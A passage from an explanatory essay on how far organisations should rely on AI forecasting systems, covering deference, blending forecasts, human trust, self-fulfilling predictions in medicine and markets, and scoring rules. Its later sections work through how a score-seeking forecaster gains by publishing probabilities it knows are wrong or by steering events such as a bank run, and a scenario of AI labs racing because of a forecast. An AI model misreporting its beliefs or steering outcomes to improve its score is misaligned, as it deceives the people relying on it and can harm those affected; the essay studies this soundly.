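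The two views can lead to different decisions when the staff know something the system doesn't. Suppose the operator of an upstream reservoir phoned this morning to say it will hold water back, and the system has no access to the agency's calls. The staff look up the 50 occasions on which the system forecast 80%. The operator had phoned on 10 of them, and the river passed its mark on 4 of those 10. It passed on 36 of the other 40. The best estimate for this morning is therefore 40%. An agency that replaces its reasons with the system's output raises the barriers, and one that weighs both does not. Weighing both also improves the Brier score over all 50 occasions, from 0.16 for forecasting 80% every time to 0.12 for forecasting 40% after a call and 90% otherwise.

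The track-record argument fails here because it compares the system alone with the staff alone. Even if the system forecasts better on average, the staff may know a fact that would improve its forecast. The argument is sound when they don't. If their 40% were a hunch that added no information to the system's forecast, moving the forecast halfway toward it, to 60%, would worsen the expected score from 0.16 to 0.20.

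Lange has three objections to replacement. First, a system may not have considered all the user's reasons, though its success encourages people to assume that it has. Second, it can entrench mistaken beliefs among people who get most of their information through it. Third, a user who gives up their own reasons may be left with none, because many systems give only a verdict. This last objection is weaker for forecasters built on language models, which usually supply pages of argument and sources. However, the written argument may not show what produced the forecast.

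Lange recommends that users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage. In Lange's view, they should withhold or reconsider deference when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that plausibly didn't figure in the system's output. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for default deference, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

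The phone call clearly falls under the fourth exception, but overriding a system often makes decisions worse. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding it at random would have introduced three errors for each one corrected, so they did better than chance, but they would have made fewer errors by always following the AI.

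As a check, Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again. If the forecast drops to about 40% when the staff tell it about the call, the disagreement is over. If it stays at 80%, the staff should find out why before overriding it. They should also remember that 4 floods in 10 is a small sample.

### Blending forecasts

An agency that can't tell which forecast is better may do well to average them. If the first forecaster gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, then

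blend's Brier score = w × first score + (1 − w) × second score − w(1 − w) × average squared gap between the forecasts.

The last term is never negative, so the blend always scores at least as well as the weighted average of the two scores. With equal weights, forecasts of 80% and 40% blend to 60%. If the river floods, the two forecasts' penalties are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, and the blend's penalty is 0.16. The more the forecasters disagree, the more the blend gains over that average. But it can still do worse than the better forecaster, whose penalty here is 0.04.

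Alur and colleagues blended their AIA Forecaster's forecasts with market prices. On the 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, where the system had lost to the market, the best blend weighted the system at 0.33 and the price at 0.67. The blend scored 0.106, compared with 0.126 for the system and 0.111 for the price. The researchers scored each question using weights fitted to the other questions, so its answer didn't affect the weights. Because the blend beat the price, the system's forecasts added information that the price lacked. By the formula above, the system and the market must typically have differed by about 21 percentage points.

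Blending did not help on the 76 market questions from ForecastBench. The system alone scored 0.075 and the blend scored 0.079. The best weight for the system was 0.87, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.00. An agency with so few questions may do better with a simple rule, such as equal weights, than with weights fitted to its own record.

Averaging two forecasters' predictions helps less when both rely on the same evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the agency's staff and its system both start from the same national weather forecast, averaging their predictions won't correct an error in that forecast. When the evidence is different, the average can also be not confident enough. On mornings without a call from the reservoir, the system gives a probability of 80% when the right answer is 90%, and averaging 80% with a lower number can't produce 90%.

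People who receive advice already blend it informally with their own judgment. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made a forecast, saw an AI's recommendation and then revised their forecast. The revised forecasts were more accurate on average. Participants who saw only one AI's recommendation gave it a weight of about 0.65 if it came from a company's system and about 0.55 if it came from a personal assistant. With a weight of 0.65, the flood agency's staff would move from 40% to 66%, which is enough to raise the barriers.

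It may be better not to leave staff to blend the system's forecasts with their own judgment. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments gives more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. Staff should therefore write down their forecast before they see the system's. This also keeps them in practice and gives the agency the record of staff forecasts that it lacked after the first year. If the agency only read the system's number, it would lose what Harford considers much of the value of forecasting, which is that the process brings experts and decision makers together to think about what could happen.

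### Whether people adjust their reliance

A track record protects the agency only if its staff respond to it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an AI adviser is. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the early conversations, then measured how often it persuaded participants in the last one.

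When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a helpful record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with an unhelpful record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the helpful model and 48% for the unhelpful one, with no reliable difference between them. Participants could not tell from the conversations alone that the model had been wrong every time. Their reliance started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. In an experiment with feedback, they trusted AI advisers more than human ones, 83% to 65%, and a good record helped AI advisers more than it helped human ones.

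The participants answered reasoning puzzles, and at least the first experiment used only university students, so the percentages may not apply to flood staff. But if people need feedback to adjust their trust, staff can't learn from experience how far to trust the system's forty-year forecasts.

Showing people a system's overall accuracy seems to affect how much they trust it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people's trust depended substantially on the model's stated accuracy and on the accuracy they saw for themselves, but hardly at all on the model's confidence in each prediction. That is a problem for probability forecasts, which are useful mainly because they distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance. Advice given in words may be worse than numbers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which an opaque algorithm gave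 people recommendations in words, concludes that they may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength. The agency could show how strong each forecast is by printing the relevant part of the record beside it: "80%. Of 50 earlier forecasts of 80%, 40 were followed by a flood."

More information about an AI's advice can raise people's trust in it without improving their judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who saw only the AI's overall advice relied on it appropriately 61.8% of the time, meaning they followed it when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. Adding explanations and a breakdown of the advice raised this to 66.9%, because participants followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%.

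### Relying on it by domain and in steps

The agency can decide how far to rely on the system separately for each kind of question. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They define a local version of their principle, which covers only the questions on which the expert has earned trust. The agency can defer to the system's forecasts of weekly floods, which have a track record, and use its own judgment about the dam and the flood wall.

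Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *The Open-Box Fallacy* for AI in areas such as medicine and credit. They argue that institutions should authorize particular uses of a model, because a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. They cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. They would authorize a use only if it has a defined domain, a way to check outputs, monitoring, a responsible person or body, a route for appeals, and conditions set in advance for withdrawing permission. Monitoring is often missing. They cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that only 9% included a plan to study the device's performance after release.

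Within a domain, the agency can extend its reliance in steps, starting with decisions where a mistake would do little harm. After the first year's test, it might let the system decide when to put crews on standby, which is cheap and easy to reverse. If that goes well for a season, it could let the system decide when to raise the barriers, though it might never let the system order an evacuation on its own.

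The agency should also decide beforehand what results would make it rely less on the forecasts, because otherwise it could explain away each bad month. For example, it could return to its staff's judgment if fewer than 34 of the next 50 forecasts giving an 80% chance of a flood are followed by one. If the system is still calibrated and the occasions are independent, this rule will be triggered by chance about 1.4% of the time. If floods now follow just 60% of those forecasts, it will be triggered about 84% of the time.

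Relying less on a tool becomes harder as people build their work around it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or biased tool wins trust early and better ones can't displace it. People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted, and a commercial tool may recommend itself over its rivals. Forethought's main remedy is to make tools open to outside inspection. It is less worried about forecasting tools than about tools that judge what is true, because a forecaster can build a record that anyone can read. That is reasonable for short-range questions, but a good record on weekly floods could also win a system lasting trust on forty-year questions, where there is no track record to show whether it deserves that trust. The agency can reduce this risk by continuing to score a rival system and its own staff, so that it always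 has an alternative whose quality it knows.

Relying on the system also allows its forecasts to affect the river. They could not do so during the year-long test because nobody acted on them. Now the reservoir operator may respond to an 80% forecast by holding water back, which may keep the river below its mark. One operator acting on the forecast is enough to change the outcome here, although Forethought expects forecasts that affect their own outcomes to become a serious problem only when people trust AI forecasters very highly.

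## How predictions change events and distort past scores

A reflexive prediction, which machine-learning papers call performative, changes the chance of the event it predicts. Some reflexive predictions defeat themselves, as the flood forecast may if the reservoir operator responds to it. Others fulfill themselves, as when a forecast that shops will run out of bottled water leads enough people to buy it that the shops do run out. In both cases, the forecaster's scores can rise or fall even if its forecasts stay the same.

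### Early work on the problem

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could never forecast the economy using theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent. They withdraw their savings, which ruins the bank. Anyone who had predicted the failure could then cite "the actual course of events as proof that he was right", although the bank would have survived for years without the rumor. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit. In a footnote, he mentioned the opposite case, the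 "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior in a way that stops it from coming true.

Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White union members in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. The exclusion left many Black workers with few other jobs, so some did break strikes, which the union members took as confirmation of their belief. To show that the exclusion came first, Merton pointed out that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit them. The union members could not have learned this from their own experience, because they had never stopped acting on their prediction.

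### When an announced forecast can be correct

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a forecast can still come true after people hear it and react. They distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls that year. All three concluded that a correct public forecast is possible in principle, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

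Their argument uses a response function. If a forecaster announces the probability p, the event's actual chance becomes f(p). A forecast is correct after its own effect if f(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Suppose the reservoir operator holds back more water the higher the forecast, so that

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.7p.

If the system announces 0%, the operator does nothing and the river has an 80% chance of passing its mark. If it announces 80%, which would have been right if nobody had heard it, the operator takes precautions and the chance falls to 24%. If the system then lowers its forecast to 24%, the operator takes fewer precautions and the chance rises to 63%. Only a forecast of about 47% matches the chance that results from announcing it.

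A square graph shows why such a forecast must exist. The announced probability runs along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, so correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The response function starts on the left side, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right side, on or below it. If it can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

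Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster needs the whole response function to calculate it, including how far people will believe the announcement. If the operator only half trusts the system, f(p) is a different line and the correct forecast changes. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

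Some response functions have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for their example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a run on a bank:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last part of the formula is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct once the newspaper prints it, and any other forecast is wrong. If the newspaper prints 30%, the product of the three brackets is 0.2 × (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.036, and the chance of a run becomes 0.3 − 0.054, or 24.6%. If the newspaper then prints the new figure each day, the chance falls to 19.5%, 15.5%, 12.7% and eventually 10%. A forecast that starts at 70% rises to 90% in the same way. The 60% forecast is unstable, because a newspaper that keeps updating ends up at 10% if it starts at 59% and at 90% if it starts at 61%.

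The choice between these forecasts matters a great deal to the depositors. Suppose ten of a hundred such banks suffer a run if each gets a forecast of 10%, and ninety do if each gets a forecast of 90%. Both records are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so nobody could tell from the scores that the 90% forecasts had caused eighty more runs than the 10% forecasts.

Whether a situation has one correct forecast or several depends largely on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers choosing a route are hermits. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation system sends everyone leaving a concert down the same fast road until it slows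 down. With hermits, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, so the response function slopes down and can cross the diagonal only once. With trackers, it slopes up and may cross several times. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is still only one correct forecast if changing the forecast by one percentage point always changes the event's chance by less than one point.

If the response function jumps, there may be no correct forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong. The flood agency's rule of raising barriers when the forecast exceeds 60% could create the same problem. If the barriers cut the chance that the town floods from 80% to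 10%, then a forecast of 60% or less should have been 80%, and a higher one should have been 10%. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting separately what will happen with and without the policy.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still always become calibrated, in a certain sense, if it may choose its forecasts partly at random. This holds even if the response function jumps, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the function because it can learn from the outcomes of its earlier forecasts. In the barrier example, the system could announce 60% on five mornings out of seven and 61% on the other two. The town would flood on 80% of the mornings with a 60% forecast and 10% of those with a 61% forecast, which is 60% of mornings overall. Anyone who pools forecasts near 60%, as analysts usually do, would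 find this system calibrated.

Such a forecaster is useless to the town. Its forecasts barely vary, and its Brier score of 0.243 is slightly worse than the 0.24 that a forecaster would get by always giving the average frequency. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts that affect events can pass every calibration test in a very broad class and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The earlier objection to calibration as a test of expertise is therefore even stronger for such forecasts.

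### What influence does to a Brier score

If a forecaster announces p and the event's actual chance is q, the expected Brier score is

p² + (1 − 2p)q.

When p is below 50%, the bracket is positive, so anything that makes the event less likely, such as a successful warning, improves the forecaster's score. The same change worsens the score when p is above 50%.

For example, a hospital system might give each of 100 discharged patients a 30% chance of returning within a month. While nobody acts on the forecasts, 30 patients return, and the system scores 0.21. Then nurses start telephoning the patients, only 15 return, and the same forecasts score 0.15. The score improved because the outcomes were easier to predict, but calibration got worse, since events given a 30% chance now happen 15% of the time. Always forecasting 15% would score 0.1275, so the system's skill score against the best constant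 guess fell from zero to about −18%.

A self-fulfilling forecast can make a poor forecaster look good. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that shops in a town will run out of bottled water before a storm, when the chance would be 50% if nobody heard the forecast. In a test that keeps the forecasts private, the system gets an average Brier score of 0.34 on such questions, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Once the local newspaper prints the forecasts, shoppers buy extra water, the shops run out 80% of the time, and the system's score improves to 0.16.

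| Forecast | Chance while nobody acts | Brier score | Chance once people act | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% that a patient returns to the hospital | 30% | 0.21 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 80% that a town floods | 80% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.58 |
| 80% that shops run out of water | 50% | 0.34 | 80% | 0.16 |

The record from before people start to rely on a system therefore measures how well it predicts events it does not affect, while the later record measures how well its forecasts match events they have helped to shape. Neither record shows how large the effect was. After publication, the water forecasts have exactly the same record as those of an expert forecasting for shops that had an 80% chance of running out anyway. Perdomo observes that data from such a forecaster can make it look as if the forecasts were very good and had no influence.

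Comparing the two records gives only a hint, because other things may have changed between them. If patients are returning half as often as predicted, the telephone calls may be working. Or the hospital may be treating healthier patients this year, in which case the system has been overestimating their risk and the calls may do nothing. Telling these explanations apart requires finding out what happens to similar patients when nobody acts on the forecast, for example by keeping some forecasts sealed.

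### Medical models that seem to work, or to fail

Much of the work on this problem comes from medicine, because hospitals were using statistical forecasts to guide treatment before anyone used language models as forecasters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two common kinds of model, those that predict whether a patient will return to the hospital and those that predict whether a patient will die. A forecast of return prompts care that may prevent it, while a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

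A model of the second type can do harm while its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and keeps treating only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit.

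In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumors and a 70% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The others have a 40% chance with it and a 20% chance without it. If the second group stops receiving radiotherapy, overall survival falls from 55% to 45%. Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who survived above a randomly chosen one who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap between the two groups has widened, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC could wrongly conclude that stopping radiotherapy had helped.

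Nor can the hospital assume that a rising AUC is a bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change means under different policies, for the simple case where the model uses one yes-or-no fact about the patient and the mix of patients stays the same:

| Treated before | Treated once doctors use the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
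| Nobody | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers many preventive treatments. If doctors start giving a drug to the patients at highest risk of a heart attack and it works, those patients' risk falls closer to everyone else's. The model then becomes worse at telling the groups apart, which the hospital should welcome because it results from preventing heart attacks.

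A calibration check would have exposed the radiotherapy problem, because the model would still be predicting 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that medical researchers check calibration much less often than the AUC. They also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed anyone's chances, so steady calibration is no evidence that a model is saving lives. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions, which goes slightly too far, because a model that helped doctors stop an ineffective treatment would leave survival unchanged but spare patients the side effects.

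Retraining a model on recent data can make a self-fulfilling forecast permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. A hospital decides not to offer it to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, it gives such patients a 0% chance. The machine may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital won't find out because it doesn't offer it to them.

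Even a correct forecast of death can prevent doctors from learning whether treatment would have saved the patient. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the forecast did no harm to that patient, but the death looks the same as one that treatment would have prevented. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers a partial remedy, giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from, and developers still have to know which outcomes were influenced.

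Models that help prevent harm have the opposite problem. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a system that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. When doctors respond with fluids and steroids and prevent the drop, the warning counts as a false alarm in the records. The model therefore appears worse as doctors respond more effectively, and the hospital may switch it off.

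Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published model based on health records. Whenever the model flagged an untreated patient, they assumed some probability that doctors would then treat the patient and some probability that the treatment would prevent the bad outcome. The model's forecasts stayed the same, but its measured accuracy fell steeply as the two probabilities approached one. In further simulations, where the model raised the proportion of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured share of cases it caught was about 40% too low, and the measured share of its alerts that were correct was about 65% too low.

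They also propose a correction. Suppose a model raises an alert for 10% of patients, and 20% of those patients go on to have the bad outcome. If the hospital knows from other evidence that the extra treatment prevents the outcome in 2% of all patients, then 40% of the alerts would have been correct without the treatment. In the simulations, such corrections recovered the model's true accuracy. In a real hospital, they would require a good estimate of how well the treatment works. They would also depend on the assumption, which nobody can fully test, that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients.

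A simpler check is to record whether doctors followed the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that an apparent drop in a model's accuracy may be a sign of success if doctors have been acting on most of its alerts. If doctors have been ignoring them, the model has probably become worse.

Most of this evidence consists of proofs, simulations and constructed examples. It shows that the distortions can occur under realistic assumptions, but not how often they have misled hospitals. The radiotherapy example does reflect a real practice, however. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite a score for small-cell lung cancer that is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

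### Epidemics, elections and markets

Epidemic forecasts have a similar problem to medical warnings, but on a national scale. If a forecast of rising cases persuades a government to close schools, the cases may never come, and critics will say the forecasters exaggerated. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of Covid-19 forecasters who responded by forecasting only short periods, in which they expected policy changes to have little effect on the figures. This protects the track record, but it excludes the forecasts governments most need when choosing a policy.

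An election forecast may lead voters to switch to the candidate who is ahead (the bandwagon effect) or to the one who is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about how strong the two effects are. If they are equally strong, they may cancel out in the vote total even though many voters have changed their minds. The media also report polls on policies, and *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes how people may move toward whichever position appears most popular.

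Even a weak bandwagon effect can turn a wrong forecast into a successful one if the race is close. Suppose a candidate would get 49.9% of the vote if the published forecast showed a tie, and each additional percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the candidate's result. If an accurate forecaster publishes 49.9%, the candidate loses. If a careless one publishes 52%, the candidate wins with 50.3%, and a test that checks only who won gives the forecaster full credit. The same error would not have changed the winner if the candidate had been losing by ten points, so a record of mostly one-sided elections should have little of this distortion.

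Testers use prediction markets as a reference forecast. An AI forecast can spoil this comparison even when it has no effect on the event, because traders may read it and trade on it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes markets as a major source of both training data and test questions for AI forecasters, and lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges that better systems will bring.

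Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, the AI system forecasts 70%, and the market price is 50%. The system's expected Brier score is 0.21 and the market's is 0.25, a lead of 0.04. If traders see the forecast and move the price to 60%, the market's expected score improves to 0.22 and the lead shrinks to 0.01. The system is as accurate as before, but the market price now reflects much of its information. A flood agency that saw only the smaller lead might decide that the system was not worth buying, even though part of the market's accuracy came from the system.

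The error goes the other way if testers measure how close a system comes to the market price, as Alur and colleagues did for markets that had not yet closed. In this example, the gap between the system and the market falls from 20 percentage points to 10 because traders followed the system. It would have fallen just as much if the system had been wrong and the true chance had been 50%. Testers can avoid both errors by recording the price before anyone outside the test sees the forecast, but that does not help if many traders are already using the same system, or a similar one, to decide what to pay.

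A price forecast can also affect the price directly. Balcarcel and colleagues borrow an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which a news outlet reports a model's forecast that oil will rise by $20 within a week. Traders buy at once, and the price may pass the predicted level before the week is over. The size of the effect depends on how much money people trade on the forecast. A system whose share-price forecasts nobody reads during a test can't move the market, but it might after it wins the test and attracts thousands of clients.

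### Laboratories that race because of a forecast

AI forecasts could also influence decisions about AI itself. In the Redwood Research post on recursive forecasting, Arun imagines several leading AI laboratories that informally agree to use a forecasting system to coordinate the release of new models. They ask it whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules over the next six months. The system forecasts that competition will cause most of them to speed up. Each laboratory reasons that if the others speed up, it would lose influence by slowing down alone, without making anyone safer. So each one speeds up, and the forecast comes true.

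The laboratories are in a similar position to the depositors in the bank-run example. Each prefers to be cautious if the others are and to race if they race. A forecast of continued caution might therefore also have come true and earned the system an equally good score. Merton described the same pattern between two countries that believe war is inevitable. Each arms itself in response to the other until war becomes likely.

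The story is an illustration, and real laboratories would have other sources of information about their rivals. A forecast that matched what they already believed would change little. They might also respond to a forecast of racing by negotiating harder to prevent it, which could make the forecast false. But if the story did come true, the system's track record would not show that anything had gone wrong. The laboratories would see an accurate forecast on an important question and might trust the next one more, giving it even more influence. A forecaster that seeks a high score could learn to take advantage of this.

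### When the influence is small enough to ignore

A forecast has no influence if the response function is flat, meaning that the event is equally likely whatever the forecaster announces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat this as a special case that ordinary machine learning assumes always holds. Many questions that testers ask AI forecasters come close to this case.

A forecast cannot change a hurricane's path, because nobody can control the storm. Nor can it change the outcome of an event that is over but not yet announced, as with FABench's question about UK growth. But a frightening forecast of how many people a hurricane will kill can reduce the number of deaths by persuading people to leave.

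In other cases people could affect the event, but the forecast is unlikely to change what they do. They may have too little time to respond, they may already believe what the forecast tells them, or they may never see it, as was true of the flood agency's system during its first year. These conditions can change even if the system does not, so a question that was safe to score last year may not be safe after the system becomes well known. Fybish and Susnjak propose that organizations place each use of a model on a grid, according to how strongly its predictions influence events and how serious the consequences would be, before deciding how much to do about that influence.

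A rough calculation can show whether a forecast's influence on an event matters for the score. By the formula above, if a forecast of p changes the event's chance by d, the expected Brier score changes by (1 − 2p)d. For an 80% forecast that moves the chance by one percentage point, the score changes by 0.006. That is much smaller than the 0.09 by which the flood agency's system beats a constant guess, but about the size of the gaps between the best entrants on ForecastBench. For a 50% forecast the change is zero, even if the forecast causes a bank run. A forecast can therefore have a large effect on the event and little or no effect on the score.

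For each kind of question, the agency can ask who will see the forecast, what they can do about it and how much that could change the outcome. Nobody who sees a rainfall forecast can change how much rain falls in the hills above the town. The same was true of the river's height at the town until the reservoir operator, who can hold back or release water, began to receive the forecasts. The agency should keep its river height scores from that day on in a separate record.

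## What scoring rewards when the forecaster has influence

The flood agency can keep a separate record starting the day the reservoir operator begins reading the forecasts. That helps only if the system keeps reporting the probabilities it believes. A proper scoring rule gives it a reason to do so only while its forecasts can't affect the outcome. When they can, a forecaster that seeks a good score can get one by predicting the event well or by making the event easier to predict.

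### Why a false forecast can score better

Suppose shops have a 40% chance of running out of bottled water if a newspaper prints a forecast of 40%. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance by a fifth of a point, because a few more people stock up, and each point taken off lowers it by as much:

f(p) = 0.4 + 0.2(p − 0.4).

The only correct forecast is 40%, since f(p) equals p nowhere else. The expected Brier penalty still has the same two parts as before, but the event's true probability is now f(p):

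expected penalty = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first part is the penalty for being wrong. The second depends on how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when the chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster can reduce the second part only by influencing the event, which this one can do.

If the forecaster lowers its forecast from 40% to 39%, the chance falls to 39.8%, so the forecast is wrong by 0.8 percentage points. Squaring that error adds 0.000064 to the first part of the score. The second part falls from 0.24 to about 0.2396, a drop about six times as large as the increase in the first part. A small misstatement therefore lowers the total, because the rule squares the error while the drop in the second part grows in proportion to the misstatement.

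Substituting the response function and multiplying out gives

expected penalty = 0.6p² − 0.44p + 0.32.

The slope of this curve is 1.2p − 0.44, which is zero at p = 0.44 / 1.2, or 36.7%. If the newspaper prints 36.7%, the true chance becomes 39.3% and the expected penalty is 0.239. The penalty for the honest forecast of 40% is 0.240, so the forecaster does better by printing a number it knows will be wrong.

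In this example the gain is less than 0.001, but it grows with the forecaster's influence. In each row below, 40% is still the only correct forecast and would earn 0.240.

| Change in the chance per point of forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Chance that results | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 36.7% | 39.3% | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
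| 0.8 | 0% | 8% | 0.080 |

With an influence of 0.5, the forecaster scores best by declaring a shortage impossible, although it will happen one time in five. The error is smaller in the last row because there the forecast almost entirely determines whether a shortage happens.

The best direction for a misstatement depends on how people respond to the forecast. In these examples, they move the event toward the forecast, so the forecaster exaggerates. It goes below 40% when 40% is correct, and would go above 60% if 60% were correct. The reservoir operator moves the event away from the forecast. With the response function f(p) = 0.8 − 0.7p from the previous section, the correct forecast is 47.1%, but the best-scoring one is 47.9%. This slight overstatement of the danger leads the operator to hold back more water, which lowers the chance to 46.5%. The misstatement is small because an event with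 a chance near 50% hardly becomes more predictable when the chance moves by a point.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds a case in which confident forecasts make an event less certain. Voters may stay at home if a forecast says their candidate is almost sure to win. In Chan's model, a candidate who would have an 80% chance without a published forecast has about a 73% chance after a correct one. A forecaster would get the best Brier score by publishing 68% instead, because more supporters then turn out, which raises the candidate's chance to 76% and makes the result easier to predict.

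### Choosing between calm and a bank run

In the previous section's bank example, a forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would be correct if the newspaper printed it. The expected penalty for a correct forecast is p(1 − p), or 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. A forecaster that picks the correct forecast with the lowest expected penalty will therefore never choose 60%. The penalties for 10% and 90% are equal, so scoring gives it no reason to favor 10%, even though depositors would prefer that.

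The two forecasts tie only because of the numbers chosen here. If the calm forecast were 15% instead of 10%, its expected penalty would be 0.1275, and the forecaster would do better by publishing 90% and setting off the run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a correct forecast that lies between two others never scores best. The forecaster therefore does best by giving either the lowest or the highest correct forecast, regardless of which leads to a better outcome for people.

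The tie also disappears if the forecaster can give a forecast that is slightly wrong. If it forecasts 100%, the chance of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected penalty is 0.054. The best low forecast is about 3%, which leads to an 8% chance of a run and an expected penalty of 0.078. So the forecast with the best expected score is also the one most likely to ruin the bank. The logarithmic score penalizes a confident miss more heavily, but even under that rule the best forecast is about 97%.

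Perdomo sees steering of this kind partly as an opportunity. In one of his examples, the event's chance is always within one percentage point of the forecast. A forecaster that stays near 50% looks calibrated but scores 0.25. One that announces 0% or 100% gets a better score, 0.01, because the outcome then matches the forecast 99 times in 100. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor of social events has to both forecast them accurately and steer them.

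If accuracy is the only goal, forecasts of 0% and 100% earn the same score here, even though one of those outcomes may be a disaster. Perdomo notes that developers can choose an objective that also rewards good outcomes. Someone then has to specify which outcomes are good, and the system becomes closer to a policymaker than a forecaster. The flood agency wanted a forecaster partly to keep forecasting separate from policymaking.

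### How large the error can be

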